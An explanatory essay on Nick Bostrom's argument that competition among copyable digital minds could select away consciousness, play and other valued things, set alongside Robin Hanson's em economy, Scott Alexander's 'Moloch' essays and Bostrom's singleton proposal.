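# Bostrom's "Evolution is not necessarily up": could competition among digital minds destroy what we value?

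## The 2004 paper: why past evolution does not guarantee a good future

"Evolution is not necessarily up" is a short section in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that surpass human intelligence. The chapter concerns a future in which many advanced minds compete and no single power is in control. Bostrom argues that competition could select against consciousness, play and other things people value, even without war or malice. He had already outlined the argument in eleven steps in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002) and given it in full in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a paper that had circulated as a draft since May 2001.

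### Minds that copy themselves

The competitors in the argument are mostly digital minds, which run on computer hardware. Some would be artificial intelligences, and others would be brain emulations, or "uploads" in the 2004 paper. To make an upload, a technician would freeze and slice a brain, scan the slices, and rebuild the network of neurons as software. Bostrom supposes that this will one day work.

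Uploads could reproduce much faster than humans. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity, whereas an upload could simply copy itself. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) pointed out that each copy would have all the skills of the original and could start work at once, so only money and politics would limit the population. He imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to make copies of herself as long as each copy can earn enough to find life worth living. Even if most other lawyers refused to do the same, a large share of contract lawyers would soon be her copies, and her attitudes would prevail in the profession.

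This is selection, which requires a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates, but does not require genes. Firms can meet those conditions. If companies that abolish long lunches grow faster than companies that keep them, long lunches will become rare, even if nobody planned that. Selection can also act on groups. *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes pressures that would favor groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

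A type's fitness is the rate at which it spreads in a given environment. The fitness function is the rule, set partly by nature and partly by society, that determines which traits spread. Neither term implies that what spreads is good. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still not be good.

### The Panglossian view

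Life on Earth began with simple replicators and now includes creatures with language and reason. Over the past few centuries, people have also become longer-lived, richer and better informed. The "Panglossian view", which Bostrom names after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, is that this record is good evidence that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will keep moving in desirable directions. He has two objections to it.

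One reason is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on a long, unbroken ascent. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so we cannot tell from our own ascent which hypothesis is true. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because only those whose history went well are there to observe it. He had already warned in *Existential Risks* that the theory of such effects is hard and unfinished. The 2004 paper allows that a close study of how evolution happened might get around the problem.

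Such work has since appeared. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), by Dan Mills and colleagues, draws on recent earth and life science to propose that human evolution may have required no intrinsically improbable steps. It challenges the physicist Brandon Carter's argument, as summarized by Smithsonian Magazine, that Earth was exceptionally lucky because intelligent life would ordinarily take longer to evolve than its star would last. If Mills and colleagues are right, we owe less to luck than Carter thought.

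Bostrom's other objection would still hold given that result, and the rest of his paper depends on this objection. Even a reliable trend can end when the conditions that produced it change. Leaving aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler again, he considers futures in which evolution keeps producing more complex and capable forms but the things we value disappear. He argues for agnosticism rather than confidence, because he thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that future conditions will favor such a course or that they will not.

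### A species out of equilibrium

Human desires can differ greatly from what would maximize fitness. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and a woman who wanted the same would become an egg donor, but hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programs would keep any number of them alive. Bostrom observes that few people have much desire for reproductive success as such. They want sex and they want children to bring up, and before contraception those desires were enough for reproductive success. Our environment has since changed and our desires have not yet adapted, a condition Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium.

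Such a gap closes with time. If technology and society froze in their present state, Bostrom expects that people would come to want descendants for their own sake, or to feel a strong aversion to birth control. Cultural change might bring this about sooner than biological evolution. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group that rejects contraception, average nine children per woman. Present habits are protected because human generations are slow. Hanson had likewise observed ten years earlier that the world currently changes too fast for Darwinian evolution to catch up, and that cheap copying would let it do so. Lenders would speed up the process by seeking out the uploads with the most extreme and pliable values, since these would be the likeliest to repay. An upload population might double in days, and average income would then fall toward subsistence.

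So the room that people now have for doing things they enjoy may be temporary, and one of Bostrom's two scenarios describes its loss. He calls it "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Much of the meaning of human life, he suggests, lies in things people do for their own sake, among them humor, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and sport. An inclination toward them was adaptive for our ancestors. It may not be adaptive in an economy of digital minds, where the fittest worker might be one who does drab and repetitive work at high intensity without ever stopping, in order to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". These workers could be fully conscious, and Bostrom would still judge their world radically impoverished. (In the other scenario, minds outsource so many of their functions that consciousness goes too.)

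Leisure might survive, because it can be productive. *Existential Risks* grants that play presumably evolved for this reason. Hanson expects selection to remove only "frills" that do not contribute enough to long-run productivity, and he counts leisure among the things in which an upload might invest. A mind that reasons better after a game of chess would keep playing, but it would give up any further games it played only because it liked them. How much leisure would remain is an empirical question about minds that do not yet exist, and Bostrom claims only that nobody is entitled to assume a happy answer. He is also skeptical that play could survive as costly display, like a peacock's tail.

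### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls the agents who keep consciousness and hobbies *eudaemonic*, from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, who spend everything they have on survival, growth and copying. The rivals could outcompete the eudaemonic agents in two senses. The eudaemonic agents may lose their resources and die out, as a species does when a more efficient one takes over its niche. Or they may survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks toward zero.

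An illustration with invented numbers, which are not Bostrom's, makes the difference plain. Let there be 99 eudaemonic agents for every fitness-maximizer, and let the fitness-maximizers multiply by 5 percent more in each copying cycle. After *n* cycles the ratio of eudaemonic agents to fitness-maximizers is 99 / 1.05ⁿ. The two groups are equal when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 cycles. The ratio has turned over completely, to 1 against 99, when 1.05ⁿ = 99², after about 188. None of this depends on how fast the eudaemonic agents themselves are growing. Suppose they grow by 1 percent a cycle:

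| Copying cycles | Eudaemonic agents | Fitness-maximizers | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 94 | 252 | 250 | about 50% |
| 188 | 643 | about 62,500 | about 1% |

The eudaemonic population has grown more than sixfold but is now a negligible share of the total. This reversal would take about 4,700 years with human generations of 25 years, or about six months with one copying cycle a day.

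Bostrom calls even this outcome a disaster. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He had been less sure two years earlier, when he wrote in *Existential Risks* that a merely relative decline "may or may not" count as an existential catastrophe, depending on how much potential goes to waste. His judgment that this outcome is a disaster depends on counting unrealized good lives as a loss. Someone who cares only about how things go for those who exist may see no disaster, since all 643 agents in the last row are flourishing.

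That second reader should still worry about how long the growth can last. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light in every direction would gain resources only in proportion to roughly the square of the time elapsed, whereas copying can be exponential. Once total resources stop growing fast enough, the fitness-maximizers can keep multiplying only by taking resources from others. The eudaemonic agents would then have to defend what they own against far more numerous and more productive neighbors, and he doubts they could do so forever.

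### Steering evolution

If only some agents choose the eudaemonic life, the others will by assumption spread at their expense. Any remedy therefore requires coordination. Bostrom thinks this could work either by preventing fitness-maximizers from arising or by changing the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents have a niche in which they are the fittest.

Bostrom calls prevention a "non-starter" as a main strategy. Error-correcting codes and repeated checks against the original could make an upload's copies exact, and encryption could ensure that a random change in a self-replicating machine simply breaks it. But minds also change after they are born or copied. They mature, learn, enhance themselves, exchange mental modules and pick up new ideas, and any of this can turn someone who loves dancing into someone who only works. To rule this out, a society would have to ban individual experimentation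 and keep its institutions from changing, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also surely upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that helped them spread. Selection could begin with these people, without any mutation, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He thinks prevention is useful only in a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

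The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help to decide who thrives, so Bostrom thinks it misleading to describe deliberate changes as help for the weak. Not every niche would need protection, and robots that own property and feel nothing could be welcome if they increased the total resources available to eudaemonic agents. A ban on ways of life that threaten eudaemonic agents would be crude and expensive, because many of those ways of life are productive. Bostrom prefers to tax them and subsidize eudaemonic minds, at a rate that lets the eudaemonic type continue to thrive. Timing would matter, because a tax that exactly cancelled the 5 percent advantage in the illustration above would freeze the eudaemonic share at its level when the tax began. That share would stay at one half if the tax began after 94 cycles, and at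 one percent if it began after 188.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would preserve eudaemonic lives without the subsidy, even though people who value such lives could pay for them directly, just as they now divide their income between consumption and investment without a special tax on investing. First, property rights may fail. Powerful fitness-maximizers could rob the eudaemonic agents or influence legislation to take their wealth, and even perfect courts would not protect the parts of the universe that nobody owns yet. Second, values may drift. If eudaemonic agents occasionally lose their taste for play, or have offspring who lack it, their type will dwindle unless at least as many agents convert to it. In his notes, Bostrom suggests a partial remedy, in which an agent authorizes a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, to reverse any change that it would not have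 approved of beforehand. Third, the continued existence of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want it to exist in the far future, but if each reasons that a single contribution would make no difference and spends the money on something else, it will disappear.

Eudaemonic agents might survive even the worst of these fears, a general war for resources. Unlike plants, agents can make treaties, and Bostrom sees no reason why eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents should fight on opposite sides. Advanced minds might also be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting others scan their minds. Rival coalitions would then compete for members, and eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms would be safe from then on. This hopeful scenario assumes that nobody uses a doomsday weapon, and it accepts the heavy losses of the war.

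### Why selection returns among rival powers

The victorious alliance in that story is an example of what Bostrom calls a singleton, though he would rather reach one without the war. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favor one another.

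Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could keep evolution under control. A country might tax its fitness-maximizers to support its dancers and philosophers. The policy would work within its borders, but it would also reduce output, so a neighbor without such a policy would grow faster. Competition would then continue between states instead of individuals, and the country would shrink, collapse or repeal the tax. This could happen quickly if populations can double in days. Bostrom adds that it could even happen immediately, because a government that foresees the outcome may cut its eudaemonic programs in advance. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can survive being less productive than it could be.

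In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical example of societies changing in this way. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, supported more people, and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. No one at the time chose this change for humanity or could have prevented it.

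Assadi nevertheless thinks that a world government is only one of three things that could stop such a process. Independent powers might coordinate strongly enough without one, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and policed the rotation themselves. Or defense might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before ships were able to reach them. Groups with eudaemonic values could even compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, and only then turn to enjoying life. Strong coordination is hardly a counterexample to Bostrom, because his definition of a singleton already covers stable alliances and shared codes. But defensive advantage is a counterexample, because a country with strong enough defenses could grow more slowly than its competitors and lose unclaimed territory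 to them while keeping its way of life.

Assadi also uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability that competition will decide the future. If we set extinction aside and assume that nothing else could stop the process, this minimum is the chance that no world government forms, multiplied by the chance that coordination then fails too, and by the chance that defense then has no strong advantage. If each of these chances were one half, for example, the minimum would be one in eight. Assadi does not argue for a particular figure.

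In 2005 Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, since human organization has grown from bands to states to international bodies. He did not conclude that people should hurry to build one. If a singleton goes bad, he writes, a whole civilization goes bad with it, and there are no neighbors left to overtake it or take in its refugees. The 2004 paper ends with similar reservations. Bostrom writes that we do not know whether the bad scenarios are the default. Even if they are, and only a singleton could prevent them, he treats the question of which policies make sense now as separate, because a singleton would lower some risks and raise others, including the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

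## The argument in Superintelligence, step by step

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*, ten years after the paper, with a narrower question. Much of the book concerns a single machine that takes control of the world, and a reader might hope that many advanced agents, each keeping the others in check, would be safer. In chapter 11, Bostrom considers what life might be like in such a multipolar outcome. The section "Evolution is not necessarily up" runs from page 173 to page 176 of the first edition. It is short because it relies on the preceding pages, which describe the economy in which digital minds would compete and how competition could break them into parts.

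### Copying and wages

Bostrom begins with an economy that has light regulation and secure property rights, where digital minds arrive fairly quickly. These minds can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than humans. Machines have so far raised human wages overall, because most need people to work alongside them, but that can change. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s.

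Digital workers would drive down their own wages too. If a worker earns more than it costs to run, its owner can profit by making a copy, and so can every other owner. Each copy adds to the supply of labor and lowers the wage, until the wage equals the running cost and another copy would bring no profit. Suppose, to take invented figures, that customers spend a total of $40,000 an hour on checking contracts, and that a digital contract-checker costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity:

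| Digital workers | Hourly wage | Owner's hourly profit per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 | $39 |
| 8,000 | $5 | $4 |
| 20,000 | $2 | $1 |
| 40,000 | $1 | $0 |

A human who needs $5 an hour to live has to leave the trade once there are more than 8,000 digital workers. Copying stops at 40,000 digital workers. If hardware ran short before then, its price would rise until the workers had nothing to spare. This is a Malthusian state, in which population grows until average income just covers the cost of living.

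In that state, small differences in cost decide which workers remain. Suppose a worker costs $1 an hour, 20 cents of which pays for computing time it spends listening to music. The music does nothing for its work. Someone then makes a version that does not care for music and costs 80 cents an hour. Owners copy it until there are 50,000 workers and the wage is 80 cents. Any remaining music-lover then loses its owner 20 cents an hour. Owners would hardly have noticed that expense when the wage was $40, but now the music-lovers disappear, even if nobody dislikes music.

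Humans are in a different position, because they can own the machines. Capital has long received about 30 percent of all income. If wages fell to almost nothing, that share would approach 100 percent of a much larger total, and even modest savings could become a fortune. But Bostrom worries that humans might multiply until their income per head was tiny, invest less skillfully than the machines, or lose their property to them. Most could end up as idle rentiers, unable to afford many of the medicines available. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, objects in *Superintelligence 18* (2015) that this does not seem especially likely. She thinks biological humans would do quite well if they held some capital, kept most of it from thieves and clever traders, and did not have too many children, and she does not consider the risk of failing at these so large.

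Grace may well be right, but her objection concerns biological humans, while the argument about selection concerns the digital workers, who might vastly outnumber them. Rich humans could support some of these workers. Bostrom remarks that a concert audience might want a performer who consciously experiences the music. But few customers would pay more for a contract because the checker had enjoyed reading it. Unless humans can entrust their savings to machines that reliably serve them, Bostrom expects the machines' share of the economy to approach 100 percent. Human patrons would then account for less and less of the demand, even as they grew richer.

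### Willing workers

Bostrom doubts that it would matter much whether the digital workers were free or owned. A free worker on a subsistence wage would spend all of it on staying in existence, and an owner would pay only for the same necessities. Even a law that set wages higher might not help, since investors could copy the workers who were glad to hand the surplus back. A commenter under *Superintelligence 18* called this fanciful, because workers so close to subsistence have little to hand back. The commenter added that selection requires only people who will make copies of themselves that earn low wages. That weaker claim is enough for Bostrom's argument. Another reader objected that emulations might inherit the evolved human reluctance to work for somebody else's benefit. But that reluctance might not apply if the employer were the worker's own clan of copies, as in the self-sacrificing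 groups that Shulman described.

An emulation's life could be very short. An employer might delete a tired emulation each evening rather than let it sleep, and start a rested copy in the morning. The copy would remember years of training, a holiday and a good night's sleep, and it would be eager to begin. Employers would have chosen to copy a mind that did not brood on its approaching deletion.

The workers would not necessarily be miserable. Under the heading *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns readers not to imagine how they would feel, because an employer could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose the most productive mood. The human evidence is mildly encouraging. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and if moderate happiness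 has been adaptive for human minds so far, it might be adaptive for similar minds in the future. But this may not hold, because happiness proved adaptive among hunter-gatherers, and perhaps only because cheerful people seemed healthy and successful to others.

Bostrom can imagine that an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes would be the most productive state in most jobs, but he can equally imagine that joyful eagerness would be. In the second case, the emulation economy could be "quite paradisiacal", with workers living in virtual mountaintop palaces that cost almost nothing. A reader of *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that the palaces would last only as long as they did not distract anyone from work. Since nobody knows which state would be more productive, Bostrom sees great value in ensuring that someone can still intervene if things go badly. He would also like the workers to be able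 to die if their lives became permanently worse than nonexistence.

### Outsourcing the mind

Pleasure and pain might also disappear. They motivate animals, but Bostrom suggests that an artificial agent might work better with an explicit utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes by how much the agent should want them. Consciousness could disappear too, either because engineers build AI from scratch to a quite different design or because emulations gradually change themselves.

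The gradual route, which Bostrom had described in 2004 as "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins when researchers learn to isolate one faculty of an emulation, such as its skill with numbers, and connect it to parts of other emulations. Modules built to a common standard are easier to combine and so more productive, which means competition favors standardization. An emulation can then send its sums to a firm called "Gauss-Modules, Inc.", hire "Coleridge Conversations" to put its thoughts into words, and finally let a certified executive module run its personal life, because the module can scan the emulation's goals and pursue them better than the emulation could. Each of these purchases makes sense for the buyer. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking are like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and they eventually lose out if resources flow from the less efficient to the more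 efficient. The process may end with modules exchanging work and no separate minds left.

It might not go that far, because a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module, so that the most efficient unit is about the size of a human mind. In a note to the 2004 paper, Bostrom refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase's work on the firm and to later research on transaction costs. A company keeps a task in-house when arranging the work through the market would cost more, and a mind might keep a faculty for the same reason. But digital modules could exchange far more information than two human brains can, which lowers the cost of buying from outside. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that human-like minds would remain the best arrangement once the limits of human neurology no longer apply.

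Whether the result would have any value depends on what the new arrangements are like. We usually value a corporation or a state for what it does for people, and we do not think a surgeon wrongs anyone by removing a malfunctioning part of an epileptic patient's brain. Most of us, Bostrom thinks, would care about a strange system as complex as a brain only if it had the capacity or potential for conscious experience. He therefore imagines, as an extreme case, a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today and nobody in it whose welfare matters. It would produce economic miracles, but no one would benefit from them. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". (People often quote the phrase as "with no children", but the first edition has "without".)

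### Traits that stop paying

Bostrom's reply to a reader who still feels that evolution, having produced minds like ours, is unlikely to get rid of them is that "Evolution is not necessarily up". He thinks the feeling comes partly from a habit of using "evolution" to mean "progress". Adam Neiblum observes in *Evolution or Progress?* that people still use the two words interchangeably every day. But a trait is adaptive only in relation to an environment, as the philosopher Charles Pence stresses. White fur, for example, hides a hare in snow but exposes it when the snow melts. Environments change constantly over the long periods in which one might look for progress.

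Bostrom repeats his two objections from 2004, that past success may have been luck and that a good trend can end. He adds a moral objection, that evolution has brought enormous suffering to humans and other animals. Its admirers may be judging it by aesthetic standards, and a future that would be fascinating to read about could still be terrible to live in.

Bostrom then has to explain why evolution favored music, jokes and dancing if they are so wasteful. Our Pleistocene ancestors did most of these things too, so our present evolutionary disequilibrium cannot explain them. Play occurs mainly among young animals, which use it to learn skills they will need later. An emulation could start life as a trained adult, and one AI could copy a skill directly from another, so both would have less need to play. Many other human pastimes may have evolved as signals of qualities that are hard to observe,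 such as health, wealth or powerful friends. A peacock's tail is a reliable signal because a weak peacock cannot sustain one.

This second explanation offers some hope. Digital minds would also need to know whom to trust and whom to hire, so perhaps playfulness, music or even consciousness would survive as proof of other abilities. Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubt:

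- Much costly display in nature exists to attract mates, and digital minds would probably reproduce by copying.
- Auditing may be cheaper. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and an auditor of digital minds could examine an agent's record, test it in simulations or read its source code. The report would still be costly to fake, but an honest agent could supply it cheaply.
- Many costly signals have no value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth. Future signals might resemble a nightingale's song, but they might equally resemble the croak of a toad.

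The point about auditing raised a question in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* (2015), an earlier post in Grace's series. If auditing is so efficient, why don't men on dates show an app in which an accounting firm vouches for their wealth, fitness and social skills? One answer was that the first man to try it would look odd, which is itself a bad signal. Another was that expensive tastes show culture as well as money, while waving a bank statement shows a lack of social skill. So convention can keep people using a wasteful signal long after a more efficient one becomes available. Lenders still stopped judging borrowers by appearances, because a lender who misjudges a borrower loses money. An employer choosing which worker to copy a million times would have even more reason to look at the audit.

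### The premises

Put in order, the argument has six premises:

1. Digital minds are possible, and people or other agents can copy and alter them cheaply. This is an empirical claim about technology.
2. Many agents compete, and no authority limits copying or protects particular kinds of mind. This is an empirical condition that Bostrom assumes in order to see what follows from it.
3. Competition is severe enough, and lasts long enough, to remove minds that are slightly less efficient. This is empirical too.
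4. Play, art, friendship and pleasure may not earn their keep, either directly or as signals. Bostrom claims only that this is possible.
5. Consciousness may not earn its keep either. Bostrom again claims only a possibility, and to judge it we would need a philosophical account of consciousness as well as facts about efficient minds.
6. A world without these things would have lost much or all of its value, however productive it was. This is a philosophical claim.

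It follows that we cannot assume a multipolar outcome would be good. Because this conclusion is so modest, a critic must give a reason to expect a future in which music survives, not just describe one. But the argument does not establish how likely disaster is. Bostrom says that any verdict on multipolar outcomes must rest on some view of how likely each kind of mind is to be adaptive, and he does not supply those probabilities. Two people could accept all six premises, and one could put the chance of disaster at one in two while the other put it at one in a thousand.

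Secure property rights would also weaken the claim that competition removes the less efficient. Bostrom imagines clans that each start with some property and choose their own policies. Clans that reproduce without limit sink to subsistence. A clan whose population grows more slowly than its capital can become both larger and richer per head, and its members could afford as much music as they liked. Selection would then be strongest among minds that live by their labor. The prudent clan would still own a shrinking share of the world if others saved more, and it would need someone to enforce its property rights against more efficient neighbors.

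### Could an efficient mind lack consciousness?

The premise about consciousness matters most, because if it is false, the future might be dreary but would not be empty. It also has the least support. Bostrom gives reasons to expect that competition would produce minds built differently from ours, but he does not show that these differences would remove consciousness.

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a thought because of its causes and effects in a mind, whatever the mind is made of. If they are right, any mind with the right functions is conscious, so an efficient mind could lack consciousness only if it could do without some of the functions that make us conscious.

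Competition might be able to remove consciousness even if functionalism is true, because functionalists care about a system's internal organization, and outsourcing changes that. A child and a pocket calculator can both give the answer to seven times eight, but they work quite differently inside, and a functionalist need not conclude that the calculator feels anything. The dispute is therefore about which functions matter for consciousness. Competition would preserve consciousness if it comes with something every capable agent needs, such as the ability to combine many kinds of information when a problem is new, but might remove it if it comes with some peculiarity of animal brains. Functionalism also allows that a closely connected cluster of modules could be conscious as a whole, even if no single module was.

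Mastery may make consciousness unnecessary, though the case for this is speculative. *Permanence*, an article on why we see no alien civilizations, quotes a character in a Karl Schroeder novel who believes that consciousness evolved to deal with unforeseen situations. We do not have to think about walking, because we have mastered it. The character says that a species that mastered physics and engineering just as thoroughly could maintain its technology without thinking at all. Even if this is right, it may not apply to a competitive economy, where rivals keep creating unforeseen situations for one another. Conscious minds might then survive in research and strategy while routine work went on without them.

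Philosophers also disagree about whether a loss of consciousness would leave nothing of value. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a thought experiment by Geoffrey Lee about aliens that are not conscious but have "quasi-conscious" states, which function much as our conscious states do. Lee argues that these states would matter morally as much as ours do. If he is right, a society without consciousness could still contain many beings whose welfare matters. But his argument applies only to minds whose states still function much as ours do, and outsourcing may eliminate those minds. Bostrom's premise therefore remains possible, though nobody has shown that it is likely.

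### What changed after 2004

Bostrom reused much of the paper's wording in the book, including the line about drudgery aimed at an eighth decimal place. Several of his revisions make the claims more cautious. In 2004 he wrote that hobbyist uploads would be less efficient and so would lose out over time, whereas in the book they lose out only if resources flow, on net, to the more efficient. He had called a world of conscious drudges "radically impoverished", but in the book he says that whether such a world would be abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished depends on the reader's theory of value.

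The book adds the objection from suffering, the explanation of play as practice for adult life, and the image of Disneyland, although the 2004 paper already had the "uninhabited society" that the image describes. In the paper, uploads mostly decide for themselves whether to copy and outsource, whereas in the book investors decide which workers to copy, so selection no longer depends on any worker's wish to multiply.

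The section also omits eudaemonic agents and the claim that it would be a disaster if fitness-maximizers crowded them into a shrinking share of the world, even if the eudaemonic agents escaped extinction. Earlier in the chapter, Bostrom allows that a shrinking human share of a fast-growing economy may sound like "modestly good news". The section also omits the proposal to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, and the conclusion that only a singleton could control evolution. The singleton appears in the next part of the chapter, where Bostrom asks how one might arise from a multipolar world, for instance if a second technological leap gave one power a decisive lead.

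## Alexander and Hanson: does competition destroy value?

Robin Hanson expects much the same competition that Bostrom describes, but he thinks most of the minds in it would have lives worth living. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks this competition would destroy almost everything people value. Both expect that digital minds would multiply until they were poor, but they disagree about what competition would then do to those minds and how much of the change would be a loss.

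### Hanson's em world

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes in detail the society he sketched in 1994. He assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", will arrive before any other kind of AI can replace human workers. In the *Introduction*, he pictures billions or perhaps trillions of ems in a few hot, dense cities, where computers and the pipes that cool them take up about equal space. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only a year or two, which feels like millennia to the ems.

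Most ems are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. All the copies of one person form a clan, which looks after its members and is legally liable for what they do. Ems spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, but they may work twelve hours of each subjective day. They give much of the work to "spurs", copies they make for a short task and then end. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's end as something they will not remember, rather than as a death. Biological humans live far from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments.

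Copying keeps wages low, as it does in Bostrom's economy. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the sum of three costs: the em's hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The share of training shrinks as copies multiply, so training that costs $1 million comes to $10 a worker if 100,000 copies share it. Hanson estimates that once there are a thousand scanned humans and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

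Ems on such wages would not face hunger, illness or dirt, since an em in a virtual world has no body to feed. Employers would mostly copy people who love their work, and each copy would remember agreeing to the job beforehand. Hanson adds that productive people tend to be happier. The *Introduction* concludes: "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

In Econlib (2016), Hanson tried to score different futures from 0 to 10, though he stressed that he wrote the book as an expert on facts, not values. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to one that reaches the em era, because civilization then has a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans die out a year later, the score drops only to 4.9. His favorable view therefore depends on accepting ems as our successors. Someone who believed ems felt nothing would score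 these futures very differently.

### The dream time

Hanson thinks the present, not the em era, is the exception. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, he calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years and grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰. This seems impossible, since our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth must eventually slow, and population will then catch up with income unless some authority limits births. Almost all animals have lived near subsistence, and so did almost all humans until about 200 years ago.

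For now, wealth protects us from our mistakes. We can have few children, spend heavily on things that do us little good, act on false beliefs, and still live long and happily. Hanson calls this period our "dream time", a name he borrows from Aboriginal creation stories, and he thinks our choices during it could likewise change the options of everyone who comes later.

Hanson does not promise that the next era will be better, and he allows in the *Introduction* that adaptive behavior could hurt life overall. But people in each era have found the next one's habits wrong or strange. Farmers did more tedious work than foragers and spent less time on music and art, and a forager might well have disowned them. He therefore asks readers who dislike the em world to study it from its residents' point of view, and to "listen to their criticisms of your era and values", before disowning their descendants.

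### Minds that edit themselves

In July 2014, after reading the page on which "Evolution is not necessarily up" begins, Alexander wrote that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another *necessarily* removes whatever is not as productive as possible. Bostrom says only that this might happen. Alexander reaches his stronger conclusion by assuming that every agent competes directly with many others for the means of survival, perhaps in less than a microsecond. He also assumes that any agent that is worse at something and no better at anything else has already lost, and that a head start helps only until the agent uses it up or its rivals copy it.

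Alexander then speculated about how conscious beings might return to Bostrom's "Disneyland without children". If agents always did the most productive thing, their economy might look to an outsider like a new kind of physics. Patterns might form in it, as they do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few fixed rules and can produce shapes that copy themselves. Such patterns could evolve and perhaps eventually think, without any agent doing anything unproductive. Alexander called the later part of the post crackpottery and noted that the new beings might fall into a Malthusian trap of their own. His idea suggests that a society of unconscious agents might still contain consciousness, but only an analogy supports it.

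The main claim depends on how far anyone can edit a mind. Hanson thinks the brain is too complex and poorly understood for people to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks to an em. Ems would therefore be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though they might be less inclined toward art, sex or parenting. Alexander replies in his review of the book, *Book Review* (2016), that small tweaks would be enough. Some antidepressants already suppress sexual desire, and stimulants keep attention on a task. An em has no body for a drug to harm, and researchers could try each change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. If employers also controlled the reward centers of their workers' brains, the workers might never want to think about anything but their task.

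Even if Hanson is right about ems, the protection would be temporary. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads would end once people could modify brains substantially or build human-level AI at a competitive cost. Alexander doubts that ems would come first, because engineers usually build a technology before they understand the biology, as they did with cars, which do not run on mechanical muscles. Developments since then support his view, as AI systems now do much skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's case for good em lives depends on ems having human feelings, and minds that engineers design from scratch need not have them.

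### The rats that gave up art

Later that month, Alexander extended the argument to competition in general. He calls the force behind it "Moloch", after the god of child sacrifice whom Allen Ginsberg blamed in a poem for civilization's evils.

Alexander imagines a few rats that reach an island full of food. They have time to make art, and each has a dozen children. Within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed, and some of each new generation die. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so it spreads until no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive art dies out. The island still has ten thousand rats, and they are no better fed than they were before the sect gave up art.

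This is a multipolar trap. One competitor gains an advantage by giving up something of value, the others must do the same or lose, and the advantage disappears once everyone has done it. Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races and in cancer, where cells multiply at the expense of the body that feeds them. Countries in an arms race would all prefer to disarm together, but the last rats might not want art back, because selection has left only rats that can do without it. The argument with Hanson becomes difficult here because nobody inside such a trap need have any complaint.

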